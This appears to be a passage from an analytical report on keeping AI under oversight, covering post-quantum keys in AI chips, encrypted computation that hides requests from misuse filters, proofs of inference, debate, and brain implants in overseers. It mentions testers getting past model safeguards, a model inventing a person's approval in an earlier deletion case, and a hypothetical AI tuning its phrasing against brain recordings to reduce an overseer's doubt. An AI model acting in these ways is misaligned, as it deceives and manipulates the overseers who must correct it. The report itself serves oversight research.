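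### How long a key has to last

Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has left enough time to replace its cryptography. Let x be the number of years that protection must last, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the current scheme. If

x + y > z,

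the organisation is already too late to avoid some exposure.

Suppose an AI chip sold at the end of 2026 has a permanent elliptic-curve key and will be in service for six years. The owner can't migrate the chip, so x is 6, y is 0, and the key has to last until the end of 2032. If the manufacturer needs three years to bring out a chip with a new kind of key, it will keep selling the old model until the end of 2029, and the last of those chips will run until the end of 2035. For the whole product line, y is 3 and x + y is 9.

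| End of year when the break comes | z | One chip sold in 2026 | All chips sold before the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | Exposed for 3 years | Exposed for up to 6 years |
| 2032 | 6 | Retires just in time | Exposed for up to 3 years |
| 2036 | 10 | 4 years to spare | 1 year to spare |

Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but a careful company sets such a deadline well before it fears quantum computers could break current encryption. None of these years is a forecast of when that will happen.

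Encryption has to stay secure for longer than signatures do. If the 2026 chip uses the same kind of key to encrypt an inspection record it sends in 2032, and the record must stay confidential for ten years, the encryption has to hold until 2042, which it fails to do on all three dates.

The value of z also depends on whichever break comes first. If there is a 10% chance of a quantum break by 2032 and an independent 10% chance of a mathematical one, the chance of at least one is 19%. The chance of a mathematical break is now especially hard to estimate because the people with the best evidence aren't publishing it.

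### Replacing the signatures

Manufacturers can already use post-quantum signatures. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published two standards for them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. Both produce larger signatures, at least 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA, compared with typically 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. A data-centre chip can easily send a few extra kilobytes with each report. This may be harder for small monitoring devices, and The Record notes that many systems may not be able to run the heavier post-quantum software.

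*Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) argues that hash-based methods will resist AI better than structured lattices because they contain fewer patterns to exploit. Ben-Sasson runs a company whose technology uses hashes, so this is not a neutral opinion. But hash-based signatures do suit firmware well, because a manufacturer signs only a few updates a year and slow signing hardly matters.

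A chip could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, as CIRG recommends for post-quantum systems generally. If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing during the chip's life and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The real figure would be higher, since an AI system that can break one scheme may well be able to break the other.

A regulator could avoid public-key signatures by sharing a different secret with every chip. Quantum computers threaten such symmetric methods much less. However, anyone who can check a code made with a shared secret can also produce one, so two rival countries couldn't use such codes to convince each other.

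Many security experts now recommend "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the whole system. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*, points out that some protections stay in equipment for its entire life. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The hardest part of a chip to replace is the public key that checks firmware updates, which is often stored in permanent memory. Once somebody can forge signatures under that key, the chip can't distinguish the manufacturer's updates from an attacker's. The manufacturer can change the attestation method through an update, but it must do so before forgery becomes possible. It must also make the chip reject the old method afterwards, or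 an attacker will request that method instead.

Even where replacement is possible, it takes time. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that operators must set up new certificate authorities before they can issue any certificates, and that the NSA's full list of steps will take months to years. By September only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they can't replace keys fixed inside chips they have already bought.

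Reports differ on the US government's deadline for moving to quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. Matishak and Martin describe a staged plan in which the most important systems change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and everything else follows by 2035. A more useful model for AI chips is the purchasing rule that requires new equipment for US national security systems to use these algorithms from 1 January 2027. A similar rule for AI chips would apply before each chip left the factory, after which no one can change its permanent key.

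Chip designers would have to cooperate. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that publicly supported a faster transition. The list includes Google and Amazon, which design some of their own AI chips, but it does not include Nvidia.

### Checking chips in person

Inspectors can check chips without relying on signatures. They can count them, compare serial numbers with factory records and look for broken seals. They don't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre were fake, checking 299 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% were fake, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

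Inspectors who visit a site can see which chips are there that day, but not what those chips computed last month. To learn that, they need trustworthy records, and electronic records would be unreliable if someone could forge their signatures. Electricity use can't replace those records, because it shows only that a site is busy.

Physical access helps cheats as well as inspectors, because the operator usually keeps the chips in its own building. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers demonstrated in 2025, extracted attestation keys from server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. Post-quantum signatures can't prevent this, because the forger has a genuine key. Regulators would therefore need seals and surprise visits even if the cryptography remained secure. They would have to recruit and train the inspectors before a cryptographic break made their signed records worthless.

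## Encrypted computation and the limits of inspection

An inspector with accurate records from a chip may still not know what the chip was working on, because a customer can use homomorphic encryption to keep data encrypted throughout a calculation. The server computes on data it can't decrypt, and only the customer has the key to the result. Rented computers would be much harder to monitor if this technique were fast, but at present it makes a language model tens of thousands of times slower.

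### Adding numbers without seeing them

Suppose a customer wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either number.

1. The customer chooses a secret key, 1,009.
2. The customer adds a random multiple of the key to each number, which gives 12 + 34 × 1,009 = 34,318 and 30 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,543.
3. The server adds the two large numbers and returns 91,861.
4. The customer divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 42.

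If the server multiplies the two large numbers instead, the remainder is 360, which is 12 × 30. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can run a whole network this way if programmers replace the remaining steps with approximations.

This toy version is not secure. Anyone who learned the original numbers could find the key by subtracting them from the encrypted ones and taking the largest number that divides both results. Real schemes therefore add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow as the server computes, and if they get too big, the customer decrypts a wrong answer, so the server has to reduce them regularly with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

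Most of these schemes rely on structured lattices, and the quantum attack that Anthropic published in November gets stronger as a lattice's degree rises. The American standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Encrypted neural networks commonly use 32,768 or 65,536, so an improved attack might threaten them first. Aaronson (2026, *Now It Can Be Told*) expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, whose larger keys would probably make encrypted computation even slower.

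### How slow it is

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that ran a small language model (8 billion parameters) on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, using one H100 chip. The system took about 366 seconds and was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier one, which took 1,651.9 seconds. Without encryption, the same job takes about 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 128 = 2 × 10^12 operations, which an H100 can do in about five milliseconds, so encryption made the job roughly 70,000 times slower.

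Writing an answer takes longer than reading a prompt, because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) speeds this up by storing intermediate results from earlier tokens, as ordinary language models do. It is 49 to 67 times as fast as two earlier systems, but its charts still show total time in hours. Adding chips doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight graphics cards than on four, because the connections between cards were too slow.

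These systems encrypt the prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. A developer who wanted to hide a training run from a cloud company would have to encrypt the weights too, which takes more computation. Even if the slowdown stayed at a factor of 70,000, the 41-megawatt training run described earlier would need about 2,900 gigawatts, most of the world's average electricity output.

### What the owner of the machines still learns

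Homomorphic encryption hides the values in a calculation but not the amount of work. The server carries out every step, so its owner can see which operations it performs, in what order and for how long. The owner can usually work out from this how many layers a network has and how wide they are. The owner also knows which chips the customer used, how much power they drew and who paid. Compute thresholds would therefore still work fairly well if homomorphic encryption became fast, although a regulator would have to subtract the extra operations that the encryption adds.

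AI companies scan prompts and answers for misuse, but encrypted ones would look like random numbers to them. A company could still run a filter inside the encryption. The server would compute an encrypted flag, f, equal to 1 for an acceptable request and 0 for a forbidden one, and return f × the answer. Someone who made a forbidden request would get only zeros. But the company wouldn't know that it had refused anything, so it couldn't ban the customer, spot one plan spread over many accounts, or notice that the filter had stopped working.

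A company that serves its own model can refuse encrypted prompts. A company that rents out chips has less control, because its customers choose the software. Those customers can already hide their data with less computation than homomorphic encryption requires, since some recent data-centre chips keep memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the processor. This slows computation only slightly, but the customer has to trust the chip. Efficient homomorphic encryption would mainly help customers who don't trust the chip.

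### Proving what a model computed

Cryptography can also help inspectors. A zero-knowledge proof of computation convinces somebody that a particular calculation produced a particular result, without revealing its secret inputs. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, explain the attraction for AI companies, which treat their weights as trade secrets but have customers who want to know which model answered them. A typical arrangement works like this:

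1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights.
2. A customer sends a question.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answer with a proof.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a company multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096, and reports the result C. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, x, and test whether A(Bx) = Cx, which takes about 50 million multiplications. A wrong C passes at most about once in a million tries if each entry of x has about a million possible values and the test uses exact arithmetic, as proof systems do. Proof systems combine tests like this with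 other steps that keep the weights secret.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. Networks calculate with rounded decimals, and converting these into exact arithmetic often multiplies the work by 1,000 to 10,000, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025). *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects several proving times:

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG-16, an image classifier | 88.3 seconds |
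| zkPyTorch | VGG-16 | 2.2 seconds per image |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Language model, 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |

An H100 could run the last of these models on 2,048 tokens in about 0.13 seconds, so the proof can take almost 7,000 times as long as the calculation. Adding processors provides only a limited speedup. *zkComposer* (2026) found that one system got no faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads were waiting for memory. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern deployed AI, found that none of the four vendors it covered offered such proofs.

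Proofs can be much faster if inspectors accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, where a proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. In the paper's own protocol, the company commits to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds to check. However, each proof exposes some weights, and checking a single path can miss tampering elsewhere. As with fake chips, an inspector would need 299 random checks to have a good chance of catching tampering on 1% of paths, and those proofs would total about a gigabyte.

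Regulators would most like a proof of how a developer trained a model. Suppose a training run has a million steps, and proving a step takes 5,000 times as much computation as running it. After the developer had committed to records of every step, an inspector could choose 299 at random to be proved. Proving them would take about 1.5 times as much computation as the whole run, or 3% as much if the overhead fell from 5,000 times to 100. Even then, the proof would cover only computation on chips the developer had declared.

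### Debate before a weaker judge

A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that its answer is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed checking answers through debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge less capable than either picks the winner.

The main theoretical result in "AI Safety via Debate" is that, with optimal play, two competing debaters let a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than as 2^n. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once found.

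The result works because any PSPACE question is equivalent to a game,

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, …, x_n).

The question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, that makes the final position φ a win. One debater chooses the moves marked ∃ ("there is") and the other chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"). If the answer is yes, the first debater can win whatever the other does. A game with 30 options per turn and 40 turns has about 10^59 possible sequences of moves, but the judge only has to check the final position of one sequence.

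Optimal play is the least realistic assumption. A real model can't search 10^59 sequences, so a debater with the right answer may lose because it can't find the flaw in a long, misleading argument. The judge must also evaluate the final position correctly, and the debaters must compete, although two copies of one model might cooperate. The question also needs a precise φ, and nobody has written one for "is this plan safe?"

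A single untrusted prover can also prove any true PSPACE statement to a judge who asks random questions. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the proof doesn't carry over to computations that consult a black box. Human judgement is a black box in this sense because nobody can write it down as algebra. Debate works better with human judgement because the judge can consult a person only about the final position, which is a good reason to use a second debater.

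### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Unlike the debate result, many results in complexity theory assume that certain problems are hard. In October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the best-known of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

ETH concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause joins at most three true-or-false variables, as in "a or b or not c", and the task is to determine whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying all the settings of n variables takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n, which for 100 variables reduces 10^30 steps to about 10^21. ETH was the hypothesis that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, which would limit how far such improvements could go.

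Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm, apart from smaller factors, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, which a Claude model found on 16 October without human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of only 18 pages, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

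The algorithm gives no practical speed-up because the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent with 1,000 variables is about 1.05n, slightly worse than trying every setting. Under the same assumptions, it drops below the 1985 method's 0.69n only at around 2^86 variables, too many for all the world's computers to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the threshold from OpenAI's actual parameters and found that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

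Encryption is also almost unaffected. It relies on particular problems being hard for typical keys, whereas ETH was about the hardest 3-SAT puzzles. Turning another problem into 3-SAT adds variables. If finding a 128-bit key became a puzzle with 10,000 variables, even a method that took 2^(0.1n) steps would need 2^1000, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. CIRG mentions one theoretical exception, a group of attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

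The refutation removes the support for some limits on monitoring. Suppose an overseer wants to find k AI agents, among n, that have all exchanged messages with one another. If ETH were true, no general method could do much better than checking about n^k groups. That limit no longer has a proof, though it may still be true, as Fortnow points out about such results. Overseers have no faster method yet, but a safety argument that relies on the limit needs another basis. Theoretical results that no efficient test can detect some hidden behaviours in a model still stand, because they rest mostly on cryptographic assumptions.

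### If hard problems became easy

A fast, practical algorithm for 3-SAT would have much larger effects, because it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. It would show that P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, equals NP. Whether P equals NP remains an open question, and Fortnow says the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October bring an answer no closer.

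Given a precise definition of a forbidden action, auditors can already check quickly whether a particular 1,000-character prompt makes a model take it. The new algorithm would let them find such a prompt or establish that none exists, whereas today's tests only sample possible prompts. A judge could also use it to settle any debate with a fixed number of turns without the debaters, though longer debates might still be useful.

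The same algorithm would break most encryption, because finding a key that fits a known message is also an NP problem. Digital signatures would fail too, as would short zero-knowledge proofs, since a cheat could search for a false proof that passes the check. Developers could also search directly for small networks with a particular ability, which might make dangerous systems cheaper to build. A regulator with access to a cooperative company's weights could well be better off overall, but two rival countries that relied on signed records to verify a treaty would not.

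Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a more favourable possibility, in which people get the practical benefits of P = NP while encryption keeps working. Fortnow thinks AI has brought this "Optiland" close, since models now find proofs for themselves. Overseers could use similar models to look for dangerous prompts and still rely on their signed records. However, they would have no guarantee that such prompts don't exist, because a model could miss one.

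## Changes to the human overseer

Debate, like most forms of oversight, ultimately relies on human judgement. Training and release decisions do too, so a drug, implant or genetic technique that changed how people judge would also change the standard developers measure their systems against.

Ratings show the problem on a small scale. Developers often assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

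P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the values that raters place on the two answers. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference u_A − u_B is about 0.4. Now suppose half the raters start taking a drug, after which only 40% of them prefer A. The combined ratings split evenly, so the estimated difference falls to zero. The model then learns to treat the answers as equally good, which fits neither group.

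### From neural signals to commands

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. Implants for paralysed people usually record from the motor cortex, which still produces signals for movement and speech when the muscles no longer respond. A speech implant works roughly like this:

1. The user tries to speak, and electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons.
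2. A computer counts the spikes at each electrode over intervals of a few hundredths of a second.
3. A decoder, which is a neural network trained on the user's earlier attempts at known sentences, converts the counts into probabilities for different speech sounds.
4. A language model finds the likeliest words for those sounds and shows them on a screen.

The best evidence comes from Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, and in daily use he rated 92% of his sentences as accurate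 or mostly correct. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two people in a separate study within the same trial typed at up to 22 words a minute.

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. If the user selects targets from a grid of N squares, the rate is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / t,

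where t is the time in seconds. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026. On a grid of 900 squares, that would mean about 1.15 more correct clicks than wrong ones each second. People without paralysis use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). So the best cursor implant is about as fast as a mouse, and the best speech implant is much slower than talking.

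Few people have these devices. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials up to 2023 and a broader one that counted 214. Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 US regulators approved the company's first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, but the implant remains investigational. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) explains the difference between approval for a trial and approval for sale.

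The surgery also carries risks. In the BrainGate trial, 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, in 12,203 days of follow-up. That is about one serious event for every five and a half years of use. Somebody who can't speak may reasonably accept this risk, but a healthy safety reviewer would be taking it for a device that works no better than a computer mouse.

### Sending signals into the brain

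Doctors have long used electrical stimulation as a treatment. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has helped more than 244,000 patients since 1997. The stimulation changes the activity of a brain region to relieve symptoms such as tremor, but it doesn't convey information.

Implants can convey simple sensations. Xing and colleagues describe five people who felt touch when implants stimulated their brains. The five received more than 170 million pulses over a combined 27 years. On 53 occasions the sensation continued after stimulation stopped, once for about nine and a half minutes.

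Nobody has written an argument or a skill into a brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that skills would be difficult to transfer because the copied brain activity, such as a pianist's, would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and senses, which practice normally coordinates. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day deliver facts or abstract concepts.

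A device would need less precision to influence an overseer than to teach them something. Making the overseer slightly calmer or more impulsive could change which risks they accepted, even if the device couldn't give them a particular thought. Doctors have described effects on thinking and mood in patients with therapeutic stimulators, though Xing and colleagues don't treat these as established risks of brain-computer interfaces.

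### Whether faster communication would help

Musk argues that brain implants could help people keep up with AI by merging with it, since the obstacle is the slow connection between brain and computer. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* lists merging with AI as one of three ways implants might matter for alignment, along with making people smarter and collecting better training data.

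The main obstacle is probably the speed of human thought rather than the connection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about ten. Other researchers object that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement. This objection hardly matters for oversight, because reviewing an AI system's work is deliberate thought.

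A reviewer might spend eight minutes reading a 2,000-word record of what an AI agent did, think for four minutes, and then take a second to press a button approving or rejecting it. A perfect implant would save only that second out of about twelve minutes. If the reviewer also writes a 100-word explanation, typing it at 40 words a minute takes two and a half minutes and dictating it takes 40 seconds, so a microphone would provide most of the time an implant could save. Shulman (2023), who studies the long-term effects of AI, also thinks the bottleneck is how fast people think.

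Better training data is a more promising reason to record from the brain. A rater who ranks four answers provides at most about 4.6 bits of information (log₂ 24) and gives no reasons. Brain recordings might reveal that the rater hesitated or noticed something odd. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists training AI systems on brain data as a possible route to safety. Recording doesn't have to involve surgery. Meta trained a decoder on recordings from nine volunteers who typed about 22,000 sentences in total, each spending ten hours in a scanner. But that decoder recovers what people typed, which a keyboard already records.

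A reaction is also different from a judgement. Jiang points out that a classifier may identify an emotion before it has become a position the person is willing to express. A rater might feel annoyed when a model refuses a request, then decide a moment later that the refusal was right. Training on the annoyance would make the model more obliging but less safe. It would be safer to ask raters for a second look when they show signs of hesitation, and to train only on what they then decide.

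### An AI system between the overseer and the controls

An overseer who gives orders through a brain implant depends on its decoder, which is itself a learned model. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) argues that neural decoders need their own safety audits, because a decoder can pass a formal test and still behave worse under disturbances that matter to the task. At 99% word accuracy, a 20-word sentence has only about an 82% chance of being entirely correct if errors are independent. The decoder's language model also tends to make mistakes read smoothly, so a missing "not" could be hard to spot.

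A decoder would also add another point where a model could invent someone's approval, as a model did in the deletion case described earlier. Important approvals should therefore go through a separate, very simple channel, such as a physical key or, for a paralysed overseer, a deliberate eye movement.

Recording an overseer's brain could also make manipulation easier. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, warn that AI models trained to interpret brain activity could exploit signals that users don't know they are giving. Suppose an AI system, using only the recordings and an ordinary screen, tried 100 ways of phrasing its recommendations and kept the one that produced the least doubt. If the effects of the phrasings followed a bell curve, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations more persuasive than average,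 whether or not the recommendations were sound.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that such systems should owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as a lawyer owes a client, and that engineers should build these duties into the design. This would restrain a company that wanted to sell the data. It offers less protection against a misaligned AI, since the AI would keep to these duties only if alignment had worked. Keeping the recordings away from the system under review is a more reliable defence. Shulman opposes letting an advanced AI read from and write to people's brains if they don't trust it, and adds that a trustworthy one would understand ordinary speech perfectly well.

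Shulman does see one possible benefit. If brain recordings could reveal lies, American and Chinese leaders might use them to confirm that each was telling the truth, which would be valuable if rivals could no longer trust signed records. But current decoders are trained on data from cooperative volunteers, and a leader could practise deceiving a decoder.

### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Embryo selection would change future overseers instead of present ones. Parents using IVF create several embryos, and a clinic tests a few cells from each. A computer adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to give every embryo a score, and the parents choose the highest. The expected gain over a random choice is

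gain = i_n × s,

where s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos and i_n is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimates. It uses an s of 7.5 points, which assumes that scientists know far more about the genetics of intelligence than they did then. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated from real genetic data that selection would add about 2.5 points on average, which is the gain that an s of 1.6 would give with ten embryos.

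| Embryos | i_n | Shulman and Bostrom (s = 7.5) | Weaker score (s = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 5.2 |

Each additional embryo tested helps less than the one before, so better genetic scores matter more. The result for any one child is very uncertain. When Karavani and colleagues looked at height in large families, the child with the highest score usually wasn't the tallest in the family. No one selected for intelligence has grown up yet, so even the lower estimates are predictions.

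A small rise in average IQ has a proportionally larger effect on the number of people with very high IQs. About 0.14% of people have an IQ above 145. Among children born through embryo selection, the share would be 0.23% if selection raised average IQ by 2.5 points and 1.3% if it raised it by 11.5. But if only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the total number of people above 145 would rise by less than 1% with the smaller gain and by about 8% with the larger one.

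Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating selection over several generations in a laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells. They estimated that five rounds could add up to 65 IQ points. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but nobody has done this safely in people.

### Smarter people before more capable AI

Some writers want to raise human intelligence (human intelligence amplification, or HIA) before anyone builds much more capable AI. tsvibt (2025) makes the fullest case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which argues that extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps AI development. The first reason given is that building an AI that reliably helps is harder than building one that causes havoc, so safety needs more new ideas. The second is that developers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, but may get only one attempt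 at making a superintelligence safe. tsvibt adds that smarter AI researchers might recognise the danger and stop.

The argument depends on that difference. If smarter people did both kinds of work twice as fast, dangerous AI would arrive earlier and safety research would be no further along when it did. tsvibt's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is devoted to ways that enhancement could increase the risk. Present-day AI research relies heavily on experiments and computing power, which supports the claim that brainpower matters more to safety. But AI systems now do a growing share of both kinds of research, so smarter people are making less of a difference to either.

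Timing is a bigger problem. A reader's comment on *New cause area*, an essay seeking funding for this work, points out that an enhanced person born today won't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The author replies that a pause in AI development has to come first, and that having enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would still cut extinction risk by perhaps a percentage point.

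That figure is easy to check. If a pause has a constant yearly chance h of collapsing, the chance that it lasts 40 years but not 50 is

e^(−40h) − e^(−50h).

When h is 10% a year, this is 1.2 percentage points, close to the author's guess. It peaks at about 8 points when h is 2.2% and almost vanishes when h is 20%. These figures assume that a pause begins and that the enhanced researchers are certain to succeed, so the real benefit is smaller. The enhancement plan therefore depends on first stopping AI development for decades.

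Enhancing adults would avoid the delay, but nobody has found a way to do it well. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers three common "smart drugs" and asked them to solve a difficult packing puzzle. On the drugs, the volunteers spent longer and made more moves than on a placebo, but their solutions were worse. Brain implants could in theory do better. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares many possible methods, using numbers that its author calls made up.

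Smarter overseers might also be no wiser. tsvibt answers that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental work, so more intelligence should improve them. This is convincing for finding a flaw in a safety argument, where being right doesn't depend on taste, but less so for deciding how much risk the public should bear. tsvibt concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

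Unequal access would make this worse. tsvibt argues that widely available enhancement would help most people restrain a reckless few, but that a small group with sole access could escape everyone else's control. IVF is expensive, so the first children born from selected embryos would mostly have wealthy parents. A laboratory that hired them as overseers might get sharper reviewers whose interests were further from those of the people the AI affects.

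### Checking whether judgement has changed

Living overseers change their minds too, and unlike emulated people, they can't be restarted every morning from a saved state. Developers can at least measure the change by keeping an archive of old comparisons and having overseers rate a sample of them before and after they start using a drug or implant. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often they prefer one kind of answer, overseers would need to rate about 400 comparisons each time.

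Developers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the overseers have improved. An overseer who now rejects an answer they once approved may have spotted a mistake, or an implant may have made them more suspicious. Developers can distinguish these explanations when they know the right answer, for example by planting errors in computer code and counting how many the overseers find. No such test exists for questions of value. Enhanced overseers should therefore have to persuade a panel of unenhanced people before a developer changes what it trains a model to value. The panel should read the overseers' arguments without help from the AI system under review.

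## Biotechnology and the cost of a single failure

Most safety plans allow for some failures and depend on somebody noticing in time to fix them, but even an overseer with sound judgement can correct only the mistakes that people survive. Biotechnology could make this approach riskier even if AI models stayed the same, because a lapse that is harmless while few people can make a dangerous organism might start an epidemic once many can.

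Developers have good reason to plan for their safeguards to fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models and has found a way past them in every system, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Testers needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer forbidden biological questions, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Such safeguards mainly give defenders time. AISI calls this an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it. The buffer exists partly because laboratory work is difficult, so advances that make this work easier would shorten the buffer.

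### Failures, chances and damage

A simple model shows how much depends on biology:

expected harm per year = N × p × D.

N is the number of failures that get past the safeguards each year, whether a person tricks a model into helping or a misaligned model acts by itself. The chance that a failure leads to the use of a dangerous biological capability is p, and D is the damage if it does. The numbers below are invented.

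| Situation | N | p | D (deaths) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Biology raises p and D tenfold each | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Developers make failures a hundred times rarer | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

Developers would need a hundredfold improvement just to return to the original risk. To prove they had achieved it, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure, a hundred times the 3,000 that support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate.

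A higher p also leaves developers less time to learn from mistakes. On average, there is one disaster for every 1/p failures. At the starting point, that means about one disaster per 100,000 failures, nearly all of which are harmless and give developers a chance to learn. In the second row, it means one per 10,000. At 1,000 failures a year, this increase in p raises the chance of at least one disaster within ten years from about 10% to 63%.

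The model probably understates the problem because it treats the three quantities as independent. Making biology easier might also lead more people to try, which would raise N. And in an average, a hundred disasters that kill 10,000 people each count the same as one that kills a million, although a society may have much more trouble recovering from the single large one.

### Cheaper DNA and design models

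Biologists can order DNA built to a sequence they specify. A synthetic gene 1,000 letters long cost several thousand dollars or more around 2000 and less than $100 by the late 2010s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* warns that technical barriers are falling faster than governments can adapt their oversight. But a tenfold fall in the price of DNA doesn't raise p tenfold, since equipment, time and skill are also obstacles.

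AI models that design biological molecules need relatively little compute. One of the largest, the Arc Institute's Evo 2, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, as Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, reports. Its biggest version has 40 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each letter, which gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

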